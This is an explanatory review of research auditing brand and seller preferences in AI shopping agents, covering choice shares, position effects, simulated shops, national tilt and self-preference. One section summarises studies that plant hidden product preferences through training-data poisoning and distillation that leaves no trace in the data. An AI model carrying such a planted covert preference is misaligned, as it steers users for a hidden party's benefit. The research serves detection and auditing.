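# Measured brand and seller preferences of AI shopping and recommendation agents

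## What is measured, and when a preference counts as unexplained

A shopping agent is a language model that searches for products, compares them, and selects or buys one for a user. Some agents work inside a chat assistant and only recommend products. Others operate a browser or query a shop's catalogue and complete the purchase. To audit an agent, the auditor sends it many near-identical requests, often in a simulated shop, changes one feature of the offers while keeping the rest the same, and counts how often the agent chooses each offer.

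Suppose a user asks for "a good stapler". The agent finds eight offers, priced from 9 to 16 dollars and rated from 4.2 to 4.7 stars, and buys a 13-dollar stapler from an imaginary brand, Kestrel. This one purchase shows almost nothing about whether the agent favours Kestrel. The offer may have had the best mix of price and rating, or it may have been at the top of the page. The agent might also buy something else on a second try, since language models usually generate answers with some randomness.

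### What a neutral choice would look like

"Good" is vague enough that quite different behaviours could count as neutral. The agent could pick one of the eight listings at random, or it could follow a rule that ignores names, such as taking the cheapest stapler above 4.5 stars, and buy the same offer every time. In either case, swapping the brand names among the listings would not change how often the agent chose each product. This is a workable test of neutrality between brands, and an agent can pass it without varying its purchases.

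An agent with no brand preference can be expected to choose each product equally often only when the products are equal and their order cannot matter. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) uses the cleanest version of this test, with ten skincare products that have the same rating, price, review count and ingredient description. One has a real brand name and nine have fictional ones, so the fair baseline is 10% each. The index is the real brand's selection rate divided by 10%. An index of 1 means no preference, and the maximum of 10 means the real brand is chosen every time.

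An even split is the wrong standard when the products are unequal. If one stapler costs 9 dollars and seven otherwise identical ones cost 10, an agent is right to buy the cheaper one every time, and one that splits its purchases evenly overpays by a dollar in seven cases out of eight. A 100% share can therefore come from a trivial advantage applied consistently, because the share measures how often an offer wins, not how strongly the agent favours it.

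Sometimes the agent isn't given a list of options, so an equal share for each can't be calculated. If the user asks only which stapler brand to buy, neutrality might mean naming brands in proportion to their sales, following the order of an independent test, or giving every stapler manufacturer the same chance, and none of these is obviously right.

### Brands, sellers and the developer's own products

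A brand is the maker's name on a product, and a seller is the shop or website that offers it. A Kestrel stapler sold on two websites has one brand and two sellers, and an agent could be indifferent between brands while strongly favouring one of the sites. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) call this second kind of preference a source preference in *Source Preference in the Wild*. An agent has one when it favours items from one source over another although both satisfy the request equally well. They identify the source by the web domain of each search result. They also explain that a high selection rate does not by itself establish a preference, because a site's items may fit the requests better or appear in better positions.

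*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader term, entity-perception bias, for a systematic tendency to favour particular brands or cultures over comparable alternatives. The main difficulty is deciding which alternatives are comparable.

A model's developer may also sell products that the model can recommend, especially its own AI assistant. This case deserves separate treatment because the developer controls the training and profits from the recommendation. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compares how often a developer's models recommend its assistant with how often other developers' models recommend the same assistant. If the figures were 50% and 30%, the gap would be 20 percentage points. Because both figures are for the same product, the comparison doesn't require deciding which assistant is best.

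The form of the question also matters. In an open recommendation, the model has to name brands without being given a list. Parikh separately asks models to name, choose, or recommend a running shoe brand, and in some runs adds "Which one would you pick?" after the recommendation. The wordings other than "name" ask for a judgment rather than simple recall. Rienecker and colleagues start from types of customer (such as budget-conscious or environmentally minded), generate questions that such people might ask, and extract the top five recommendations from each free-form answer.

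When a model chooses from a fixed list, the auditor supplies the candidates, so the task tests only how the model compares them. In an open recommendation, the model must recall the candidates itself, so a stapler brand it never recalls will score zero even if it would beat every rival in a list. An agent that searches the web before buying is somewhere between the two, because its search query partly determines which offers it compares.

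### Choice share, odds and matched pairs

An option's choice share is the percentage of trials in which the agent chooses or recommends it. If an agent buys Kestrel in 50 of 200 trials, Kestrel's share is 25%. When each answer names five brands, the shares add up to 500%, so a 25% share there is much weaker evidence of a preference than a 25% share of single purchases.

Auditors usually report differences in percentage points. A rise from 25% to 35% is ten points, or a relative increase of 40%. Statistical models tend to use odds instead, which are the chance that the agent chooses an option divided by the chance that it does not. A 25% share is odds of 1 to 3, and a 90% share is odds of 9 to 1. Odds are useful because a share cannot exceed 100%, so the same effect adds fewer points when the share is already close to that limit. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a 50% share by ten points,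 to 60%, but raises a 90% share by only about three points, to about 93%.

When an offer's share of choices is close to 100%, it hardly rises as the agent's preference gets stronger. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this problem by raising the price of the favoured offer until the agent chooses it only half the time. The price-equivalent is the extra price at that point. For example, if the agent chooses a 10-dollar stapler half the time when its price is raised to 11 dollars and the matching stapler stays at 10 dollars, the price-equivalent is 10%.

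That measurement needs a matched pair, meaning two offers that are equal in everything the auditor controls except the feature under test. Suppose Kestrel and a second imaginary brand, Harrow, each offer a 12-dollar stapler with 4.5 stars, 800 reviews and the same specification, so that only the name differs. Such pairs are rare in live search results, so Song and colleagues match more loosely. They pair results from different sites when a language model judges that both satisfy the same set of the user's requirements. The model sees the title and a snippet of text, with the source names removed. Offers paired like this can still differ in ways the user never mentioned.

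Even a perfectly matched pair of offers has to appear in some order. Suppose the agent picks Kestrel in 100 of 100 trials with Kestrel on the left, and in 20 of 100 with Kestrel on the right. The 80-point difference is the position effect, the change in an offer's share that comes only from where it appears. Counterbalancing, which means showing each option equally often in each position, gives Kestrel an average of 60% and Harrow 40%. The auditor can attribute only this 20-point gap to the name.

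Counterbalancing the order of two offers can hide a position bias. An agent that always takes the left-hand offer will split a counterbalanced pair 50/50, and so will an indifferent agent. Reporting the share of choices separately for each position distinguishes these two agents. Buecheler and colleagues caution against reading the balanced average as a preference free of position, because it describes what the agent does when each order is equally common. The researchers also alternate which of the two products carries the seller's claim under test, in case the products differ slightly.

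For longer lists, Song and colleagues rotate the offers. They show a list of eight offers eight times, moving every item along one place each time, so that each offer occupies each slot once. The agent may select several items from one list. They then compare two matched offers slot by slot. If the agent selects Kestrel when Kestrel is in slot three, but does not select Harrow when Harrow is there, the comparison counts as +1. The reverse counts as −1, and selecting both or neither counts as 0. A plain average of these numbers would favor sites that were mostly compared with weak rivals, so they fit a Bradley–Terry model, which is related to chess rating systems and adjusts for the strength of the rivals. A final score of +10 means that the model predicts offers from that site will be selected ten percentage points more often than offers from an average site.

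Two cautions apply to these scores. Song and colleagues call a site neutral when the evidence for a lean in either direction is too weak, so a neutral site may still lean one way. Rotation puts each item in every slot equally often, but it mostly keeps the same items next to each other. If Harrow starts directly below Kestrel, it stays there in seven of the eight lists.

### The layers of an observed preference

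Suppose an agent picks Kestrel in 45% of 400 purchases in the eight-stapler shop, where an equal share would be 12.5%. An auditor can remove the possible explanations one at a time, keeping the earlier changes in place, and rerun the trials after each change. The results might look like this.

| Change to the test | Layer it removes | Kestrel's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45% |
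| Same price, rating and specification for all eight | Stated merits | 34% |
| Every offer rotates through every slot | Position | 26% |
| "Our best-selling model" deleted from Kestrel's listing | Seller claims | 20% |
| "Favour brands we stock all year" deleted from the agent's instructions | Operator instructions | 18% |

This leaves 5.5 points above an equal share, some or all of which could be random variation. With 400 independent trials, a measured share of 18% has a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so an equal share, 12.5%, falls outside it. With 40 trials the margin would be about twelve points, and the auditor could not distinguish the difference from chance. The unexplained preference is the favour that remains after accounting for random variation, the product's stated merits, its position, the seller's claims and the operator's instructions.

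For two offers, the simplest model of all this is a sum:

log(odds of Kestrel over Harrow) = merits + position + claims + instructions + remainder

Each term on the right is the difference between the two offers in that respect, and random variation appears as uncertainty in the estimates. If every other term is zero, a remainder of about 0.4 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% share for Kestrel.

Treating the layers as a sum is convenient but may well be wrong. An agent might use brand names only to break ties, so that the name has no effect when one stapler is clearly better but determines the choice once the auditor has made the staplers identical. The size of the remainder would then depend on how close the contest is, and the sizes of the other layers on the order in which the auditor removes them. A figure from identical products does not carry over to an ordinary shop, where products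 are rarely identical.

Separating the layers also takes some judgment. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is a seller's claim, but if true, it may also be evidence of quality. Buecheler and colleagues accept that for such claims their method measures information and presentation together. They can isolate presentation only where both versions state the same fact, as when one listing states that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product and the other that 1 out of 10 returns it.

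Operator instructions come from the business that deploys the agent, and the user may never see them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers (the businesses that build on its models) and users. It also refers to a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. Such a commitment covers the model's maker, but a shop that runs its own agent has other incentives. *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, an article from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports economists' argument that a platform or retailer that owns "bowling-shoe" agents, which customers only borrow, has reason to design them in the seller's favour. If the owner does this through written instructions, an auditor who can delete those instructions can measure their effect.

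Outsiders can rarely separate a commercial assistant's brand preferences from its other reasons for recommending a product. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT selects products using the user's request and context, data such as prices and descriptions, OpenAI's safety standards and policies, and responses the model generates before it considers any new search results. It ranks merchants by factors such as availability, price, quality, and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller. Product results are separate from advertisements. The page gives no fixed weights, and the importance of each factor changes with the request, so an outsider can't calculate how much of a brand's share the published factors explain. A learned brand preference could also enter through the responses the model generates before searching.

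### Unexplained, unjustified and planted

A preference is "unexplained" when the auditor cannot account for it, even if the agent chose well. Suppose Kestrel staplers jam less than others, and thousands of reviews in the training data mention it. A model that leans towards Kestrel is then serving the user well, but the auditor's controls cannot account for the preference because the eight listings omit this information. The remainder could be exactly the same size if Kestrel's staplers were ordinary and the company had merely advertised more. A preference is unjustified when it would not survive full knowledge of the products and of what the user wants. Establishing that takes evidence from outside the choice experiment, such as durability tests or return rates.

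This also limits what identical listings can show. In Chu and Hou's design, only the real brand among the ten has a history. A careful human shopper might also choose the one familiar name, because an established firm has a reputation to lose. Departure from 10% is a sound measure of reliance on the name, but whether that reliance is unfair depends on how informative the name is.

A planted preference is one that someone deliberately trained into a model to benefit a particular party. The definition depends only on origin and intention, so a planted preference can still be justified. For example, a company could plant a preference for a product that happens to be the best available. An operator's written instruction to favour Kestrel, even a deliberate one, doesn't count because it sits outside the model and its effect ends when someone deletes it. A preference that arose because the training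 data happened to contain a lot of praise for Kestrel doesn't count either.

Researchers have planted preferences in models to study them. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes adding conversations to the training data in which a user asks which of two printer brands is more reliable and the assistant always favours the same one. The planted preference needs no secret trigger phrase, so it could affect every user. The researchers picked the favoured product in each pair at random, which keeps the models' existing preferences from systematically helping or hindering the attack. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) uses matched pairs of sentences to test whether the model assigns a higher probability to a sentence that favours the promoted name than to the same sentence with the two names swapped.

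Reading the training data may not reveal a planted preference. *Distill to Detect* (2026) plants a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta to simulate a model that covertly advertises. A "teacher" model is given the preference in its instructions. A second model then learns to match the teacher's word probabilities on unrelated material, so the training text contains nothing that promotes the drink.

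In a choice experiment, a preference of this kind would be part of the remainder, along with brand knowledge, mere familiarity and anything else the auditor failed to control. Kestrel's 5.5 points would look the same whether they came from honest reviews or a paid insider at the developer. The auditor needs a baseline for comparison, the size and spread of unexplained preference in models with no known planted preference. If such models typically stayed within two points of equal shares, 5.5 points would call for an investigation. If they commonly differed from equal shares by twenty points, someone could plant a ten-point advantage for Kestrel and the auditor probably couldn't detect it from choice shares alone.

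## Which brands models name and recommend when given no list

An audit that asks for open recommendations, such as "Which stapler should I buy?", is the easiest kind to run and the closest to how people use a chat assistant. But it lacks most of the controls of a matched-pair test. There are no prices or positions to equalise, and the products' real merits, or whatever the model has learned about them, affect every figure.

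### From a question to a choice share

The auditor writes the questions, sends each one to the model many times, extracts the brand names from the answers, merges different spellings of the same name, and computes each brand's share. A mistake at any step can make the model appear to prefer a brand when it doesn't.

The wording of a question determines the criteria by which brands are compared. A request for a stapler "for a small school with no money" favours cheap brands. Auditors who need hundreds of questions often have a language model write them. Rienecker and colleagues used GPT-4o for this and checked the questions by hand. One of the three assistants they tested was ChatGPT-4o, so any assumptions about customers built into GPT-4o could affect both the questions and the answers. Questions meant to exclude brand names can also include them by mistake. Żatuchin (2026) reports in *Measuring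 Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* that a set of 250 questions he had earlier described as free of brands included one comparing Salesforce with HubSpot.

The number of repeats matters most for rare brands. If a model mentions a brand in 10% of its answers, there is about a one-in-five chance that 15 answers will all omit it. Żatuchin put 50 buying questions to six models, 15 times each. Ten answers typically contained 93% to 95% of the brands found across all 15, but for each of the five models without web search, the last answer still added a new brand on 9 to 11 of the 50 questions. Measuring how often a model mentions a brand is harder than finding the brand at all. With 15 answers, a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way.

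No single number of repeats suits every audit, as Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, concludes from a reanalysis of how many brands each answer contained. For 250 different questions, one or two answers each were enough to tell the questions apart reliably. For five versions of one gift question, five answers each were far too few. He estimates that only 27% of the variation between the averages reflected real differences between the versions, and the range of uncertainty runs from zero to 52%. (Żatuchin heads Rankfor.AI, a company that sells audits of this kind.)

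Errors in extracting brand names from answers can inflate brand counts. The first published counts for one of the reanalysed studies came from a search for lower-case strings of letters. This search found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, because "ey" also occurs in words such as "they" and "money". The count fell to 437 with whole-word matching and checks on capitals and context.

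A language model avoids that mistake, but its classifications vary. For the six-model audit, Żatuchin used a Gemini model to identify which capitalised phrases were organisations that offered the product. A filter had already discarded many one-word names that appeared only once. Restoring the eligible ones changed the set of brands in 11% of the 4,500 answers. Rerunning the model on every phrase changed it in 50%. No person has checked which version is right. The method also counts every mention, so an answer that warns against Kestrel adds to Kestrel's total.

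An auditor who merges spellings must also decide whether "Kestrel Pro" is a separate brand from "Kestrel" and whether to count a subsidiary as its parent. If two names each appear in 20% of answers, but never together, merging them gives one brand that appears in 40%.

Finally, a brand's share depends on whether the auditor counts answers that recommend nothing. Rienecker and colleagues found that GPT gave a direct recommendation 97.5% of the time and Gemini 73%. Suppose 27 of 100 answers recommend no brand and 60 recommend Kestrel. Kestrel's share is 60% of all answers, but 82% of the 73 that recommend a brand.

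### Early tests of global and local brands

Research on recommender systems had long documented popularity bias, in which already popular items get a disproportionate share of the exposure. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) examined this bias in language models. In *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) tested the more basic question of whether models associate global brands with good qualities and local brands with bad ones.

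Researchers gave four models sentences with a gap to fill. In one version, the sentence named a brand, such as Nike, and the model completed it with "fashionable", "unfashionable" or "alright". In the other, the sentence included the adjective, and the model chose between a global brand, a local brand and "a glocal brand", meaning one that adapts worldwide products to local tastes. The brands came from 15 countries and sold shoes, clothing, drinks or electronics. The researchers shuffled the options so that no type of brand always came first.

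The statistic, Kendall's tau, compares answers two at a time. A pair counts in favour of the hypothesis if the answer with the more global brand also has the more flattering adjective, and against it if the order is reversed. Tau is the surplus of favourable pairs over unfavourable ones, scaled to run from −1 to +1, where 0 means no association.

GPT-4o had the highest values, 0.394 when it chose adjectives and 0.570 when it chose brands. This variant of the test used only the phrases "global brand" and "local brand", with no brand names. With real names, the values were 0.143 and 0.058. Most of the association therefore seems to attach to the words "global" and "local", not to Nike or its rivals. Even the variant with names doesn't isolate their effect, because its sentences also labelled each brand as global or local.

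The results for Gemma-7B, a small Google model, were weaker still. Its tau for choosing adjectives in the nameless variant was 0.047, with a p-value of 0.1466. If there were no association, chance would produce a value at least that far from zero about 15% of the time. Kamruzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that this is the only result in that variant that isn't statistically significant. When they pool both variants, all eight results are significant, but four of the taus are below 0.1. With thousands of test items, even a very weak association can be significant.

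A small change of context could also reverse GPT-4o's preference for global brands. In another experiment, researchers told the model which country the buyer came from and that a global and a local brand cost the same. It suggested the local brand 75% of the time, although for electronics it suggested the global one 98% of the time.

### Customer profiles and the tilt towards American brands

Rienecker and colleagues studied the advice models give rather than their word associations. They wrote 23 questions for each of nine types of customer on each of ten topics, or 2,070 in all. Six topics were commercial, such as laptops and hotel chains, and four were cultural, such as universities and wine regions. In March 2025, they put the questions in English, from Sweden, to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all of which have since been replaced by newer models.

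Each model had a clear favourite in most topics. Samsung was among the top five recommendations in 91% of Gemini's smartphone answers, 97% of GPT's and 100% of DeepSeek's. Hotel answers varied more, with Marriott appearing in 64% of Gemini's, 77% of GPT's and 43% of DeepSeek's. Averaged over the ten topics, the favourite appeared in 71% of Gemini's answers, 76% of GPT's and 70% of DeepSeek's. Shares of this size are therefore common in models with no known planted preference, at least when an answer can include five names.

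To measure national tilt, the researchers sorted the recommended brands by headquarters location, then took the logarithms of the ratios of American to European and American to Asian recommendations. The table converts the average logarithms back to plain ratios, so a value of 2 means two American recommendations for every one from the other region.

| Topic | Gemini: US to Europe / US to Asia | GPT: US to Europe / US to Asia | DeepSeek: US to Europe / US to Asia |
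|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 2.4 / 4.3 | 3.1 / 2.4 | 2.0 / 2.1 |
| Hotel chains | 5.1 / 12.7 | 3.2 / 11.1 | 3.3 / 6.4 |
| Laptops | 80 / 1.1 | 143 / 2.1 | 56 / 1.7 |
| Running shoes | 4.8 / 6.8 | 4.4 / 7.2 | 3.0 / 9.1 |
| Smartphones | 11.7 / 1.0 | 18.0 / 0.7 | 4.1 / 1.0 |
| Telecom services | 21 / 36 | 3.8 / 140 | 4.8 / 23 |

The ratios vary widely by topic, and some of the largest arise because one region has few suitable brands. Hardly any major laptop brand is European, for example, so a model with no national leaning would still produce a very high ratio for laptops. A neutral model would score 1 only if both regions offered equally many suitable brands, and the method does not adjust for differences in that number. Rienecker and colleagues also write that the ratios for Gemini and GPT approach or exceed 7 to 1 in all comparisons, but their results tables include much lower ratios,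 such as 2.4 for GPT on electric cars against Asian brands.

They describe DeepSeek, the Chinese model, as more balanced, but for brands the difference is modest. Across the six commercial topics, the geometric mean ratio of American to European brands is about 10 for Gemini, 9 for GPT and 5 for DeepSeek. The ratios of American to Asian brands are about 5, 6 and 4, respectively. For running shoes, DeepSeek leaned further away from Asian brands than either American model did. The models differed most on weekend destinations, where Gemini recommended about 47 American cities for every European one, while DeepSeek recommended nearly three European cities for every American one.

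### From naming a brand to picking one

An answer that recommends five products doesn't show which one the user, or an agent acting for the user, would end up with. Parikh measured how much the leading brand changes as questions shift from asking models to recall a brand towards asking them to choose one. Between 30 September and 10 October 2026, he asked 102 models about 42 categories, from soft drinks to cloud providers. He put each one-name question to each model eight times. He put the two-step version, which asks for a recommendation and then "Which one would you pick?", to each model four times.

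| Question | Categories where the panel's most common brand differs from the one it names | Answers matching the brand the model itself usually names |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick | 26 of 42 | 31% |

For running shoes, the panel names Nike but picks Brooks. The leading brand also changes from Delta to Singapore Airlines, from Walmart to Aldi, from Chrome to Firefox and from WhatsApp to Signal. Random variation does not plausibly explain these differences, because two halves of the naming runs agreed on the leading brand in every category. The answer format doesn't explain them either. The naming question, unlike the two-step version, told models to reply with the name only, but when Parikh dropped that instruction, the leading brand still differed between naming and picking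 in 64% of categories.

The named brand appears in 83% of the recommendation lists and comes first in 60% of those, but the model picks it from only 37% of the lists that contain it. The typical list has four brands, and Parikh calculates that drawing from the lists at random would select the named brand 30% of the time. First place in a list is therefore a weak guide to the pick. In the audit by Rienecker and colleagues, 86% of GPT's running-shoe answers included Nike, but its final choice could still be Brooks.

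The models also move towards the same alternatives. The most common brand accounts for 76% of the panel's answers when the models name one, and between 60% and 69% for the other three questions. For each of the 12 developers with at least three models in the panel, the leading brand changed between naming and picking in 55% to 74% of categories. Many of the 102 models come from the same developer and are probably closely related, so their results are not independent. Still, a preference found in one model may be common to most of them. Parikh traces the shift mainly to preference optimization, the training stage in which a model learns which of two answers is better.

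Parikh describes the named brands as market leaders and the picked ones as mostly niche or specialist, but doesn't test this against sales data. The description fits Signal, DuckDuckGo and the coffee roaster Stumptown. It fits less well with several other picks, such as Apple for laptops, Sony for cameras, Hyundai for electric cars and Chase for credit cards.

A few words in the question can change whether a model appears to favour Nike or Brooks. An auditor's comparison of two models, or of two versions of one model, is therefore informative only if the questions are identical.

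### Recommending the developer's own assistant

The largest gap in Parikh's panel concerns AI assistants. When asked to recommend one, Anthropic's models name Claude, Anthropic's own assistant, in 92% of answers, while other developers' models name it in 15%. Parikh writes that models in general favour their own developer's assistant, but he gives figures only for Anthropic. He also discloses that Claude helped run the tests, analyse the results and draft the text.

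One possible explanation is that a model favours the model it identifies as. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) told models to put one of two names, such as GPT or Claude, beside each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. GPT-4o sorted 90% of the words in its own favour in the ChatGPT web interface, but only 51%, no better than chance, through the API, which software and most researchers use.

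The researchers suspected that the web version starts with a hidden instruction that identifies the model as ChatGPT, and that the API version had no such instruction. When they added a line to the API requests identifying the model as ChatGPT, the figure rose to 91%. When the line identified the model as Claude, the figure fell below 1% and the model favoured Claude instead.

The effect also appeared in product ratings, but it was much weaker. GPT-4o rated a proposal for security software on a seven-point scale. When told that it was ChatGPT, its average rating was 5.74 if the software ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When told that it was Gemini, its average was 5.60 for the GPT version and 5.88 for the Gemini version. Across twelve such comparisons on two models, each run with a true and a false identity, the models rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly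 higher in 20 of 24 tests.

If the same mechanism is behind the 92% figure, Claude's share should fall when Anthropic's models are given a different identity, and it might also fall when another business runs the model under its own brand name. Parikh reports no test that changes the model's identity. A deliberate effort by Anthropic to promote Claude could produce the same gap, as could training data that describes Claude favourably. The comparison with other developers' models shows that Anthropic's models favour Claude, but it does not identify the cause.

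Models do not favour everything their developer sells. Parikh reports, without giving figures, that Google's models recommend Google Search and Chrome less often than other developers' models do. This is hard to predict from the word-sorting results, so a model's association with a company's name evidently need not lead it to recommend that company's browser. In the word-sorting tests, Lehr and colleagues also found that assigning a model an identity shifted its favour towards the matching company. GPT-4o preferred OpenAI to Google in 98% of word choices when told that it was ChatGPT and in 10% when told that it was Gemini.

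### What market data can and cannot settle

Some of these findings need no outside benchmark. The change from Nike to Brooks is a difference between two answers from the same models, so it holds whatever share either brand deserves. But a claim that American brands get too large a share requires a standard for what their share should be.

Rienecker and colleagues compared the models' recommendations on several topics with outside data. They report that the top ten running-shoe brands by global sales include four American, three European and three Asian companies, while the models recommended mostly American ones. But their source ranks footwear companies in general, and counting companies doesn't account for how much each one sells. For weekend destinations, they used the cities most visited by international travellers, eight of which are in Asia. People usually take weekend trips close to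 home, so this list is a poor guide to what a good answer would be. The outside data fits the topic best for universities. The top ten of the 2025 QS ranking has five European, four American and one Asian institution, while the models' top tens were mostly American.

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, listed the competing brands before the main test so that brands that no model recommended would still appear in the results. They took most names from market-share data and from BrandZ, a database on how consumers see brands, and added others that had come up in trial answers. Then they told six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that they were looking for a cordless drill, a hiking jacket, a coffee maker, cat food or a boat cruise. Each model answered 40 times per category, naming up to five brands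 each time, with web search turned off.

Many established brands never appeared, including L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer for jackets, Craftsman and Black+Decker for drills, and Braun and Philips for coffee makers. With 240 answers per category, a brand that never appeared could still have a true mention rate of up to about 1%. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every drill answer. Since an answer could hold only five brands, all six models always gave the same five names, and only the order differed.

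A brand's popularity, measured by BrandZ's score for how readily it comes to consumers' minds (salience), explained little of its prominence in the recommendations. Among cruise lines, Viking ranked high with a salience of 70, while Disney scored 111 and hardly ever appeared. The best predictor of prominence was how often people searched for a brand on Google, followed by how much they discussed it online. Advertising spending added almost nothing once the analysis included the other measures. These are correlations across 82 brands, so they don't establish whether search interest affects the recommendations or both reflect something else, such as product quality.

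A share of zero also does not necessarily mean that a model rates the brand poorly. When Malthouse and colleagues described customers and their needs in detail, Craftsman appeared in 35% of answers and L.L.Bean in 5%. When they used phrases from the brands' own marketing, still without naming the brands, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. The models had information about both brands that an ordinary request did not elicit.

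Sales and search interest don't measure quality. Recommending DeWalt over Black+Decker may be sound advice for a builder but a waste of money for someone who wants to hang one shelf, and the request for a drill included no information about the user. None of the four audits compares its recommendations with product tests, failure rates or prices, so it is unclear how much of DeWalt's 100% share reflects good advice and how much reflects unexplained preference.

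## Position, price and badges in simulated shops

A simulated shop gives the auditor control that open recommendations do not. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built one called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator) in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. It has a single page of search results, with eight offers in two rows of four. The researchers copied eight Amazon listings for each of eight categories: toothpaste, toilet paper, staplers, mousepads, office lamps, iPhone 16 Pro covers, fitness watches and washing machines.

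In each trial, software opens the page and sends a model a screenshot, along with a request for "a good" stapler, or another type of product, for someone who has given no particular requirements. The model is instructed to judge what would suit a typical person, explain its reasoning and select one product. The trial ends when the model declares its choice.

The researchers ran simple tests on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then studied three in detail: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They turned off the step-by-step reasoning that some models can do before answering, partly because it is slow and partly to keep the models comparable.

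### Tests with one right answer

Some of the tests have an objectively correct choice. In one, all eight offers are identical except that one costs slightly less. In another, one offer is rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest. The prompt doesn't tell the model to look for either difference. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model bought one of the seven worse offers. A model choosing at random would do so 87.5% of the time.

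| Model | One offer 1% cheaper | One offer 10% cheaper | One offer rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly did better. However, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never missed a 1% discount but missed the better rating about four times as often as its predecessor did. Models also failed less often when the differences were larger. When all eight offers had random prices with a spread of 30 cents, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest one 12.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% when the spread was 20% of the average price.

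The models' explanations of their failures fall into three groups. In some, the model treated all eight offers as identical. In others, it identified the best offer but bought another without saying why. In the rest, it dismissed the best offer for a stated reason, such as that the low price might be a display error or that the "standard" price was safer. These explanations may not describe what produced the choice, but those in the last group rule out a simple failure to read the page.

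When the prompt specified a brand, a colour or a budget that only one product met, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always bought that product. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of trials. An agent's own preferences therefore matter most when the user's request leaves the choice open.

### Product shares with the original listings

The researchers next gave each model the original Amazon listings 1,000 times per category, randomizing their positions. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the fitness-watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25%. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error on a 45% share is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. Some products, including the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers, never sold.

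The shuffling rules out position as an explanation, but the eight watches still differ in price, rating, number of reviews, picture and description as well as brand. Claude Sonnet 4 may favor the name Fitbit, or it may just give more weight than the other two models to something the Inspire does well. To separate these explanations, the researchers needed to vary the features independently of the products.

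### The randomized shop

They generated 500 random versions of the page for each category. In each version, they shuffled the eight products and changed several other features:

- They multiplied each price by a random factor, which lay between about 0.74 and 1.35 roughly two-thirds of the time.
- They moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars, so a 4.5-star product could have anything from 4.1 to 4.9 stars.
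- They multiplied the number of reviews by a random factor with a much wider spread.
- They put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four offers, an "Overall Pick" tag on one of the others, and a tag such as "Only 3 Remaining" on one that had neither.

Because these changes are random, they have no systematic connection with the products' real quality. So if offers with an "Overall Pick" tag sell more, the tag is the cause.

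To estimate the effects, the researchers used a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices from a list. It gives every offer a score, called its utility:

utility = position + badges + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product effect + random noise

The position term has one number for the row and another for the column. The bottom row and the fourth column score zero as the reference points, so the top row's number measures its advantage over the bottom row. Each badge adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Price enters as a logarithm, so a 10% increase has the same effect for a stapler as for a washing machine. The number of reviews also enters as a logarithm, but the star rating enters linearly, so each tenth of a star adds the same amount.

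The product effect, which economists call a fixed effect, is a separate constant for each product. It combines the effects of everything about the product that the researchers did not vary, including the brand, the picture and the description. A high constant for the Fitbit Inspire would mean that the agent buys it more often than its price, rating, reviews, badges and position can explain. It wouldn't show whether the reason was the name Fitbit, the photograph or a feature in the title.

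The noise term represents whatever makes the agent choose differently between trials with the same scores. If the noise follows a particular bell-like distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the probability of a choice has a simple form. Leave out the noise, raise *e* to the power of each offer's score, and divide by the total for all eight offers:

share of an offer = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the eight offers

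It follows that adding an amount *d* to an offer's score multiplies its odds by exp(*d*), whatever the other offers are.

The estimates probably leave out the products that the agents liked least. If an agent never chooses a product, the best-fitting constant for it is minus infinity, and software usually drops such products. In a text-only version of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 made 4,000 choices among eight offers, which should give 32,000 lines of data, but the analysis has only 24,500. The missing 7,500 lines are exactly what 15 of the 64 products would contribute at 500 trials each, so Claude apparently never bought those 15, despite large random changes to their prices and ratings.

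### Position effects

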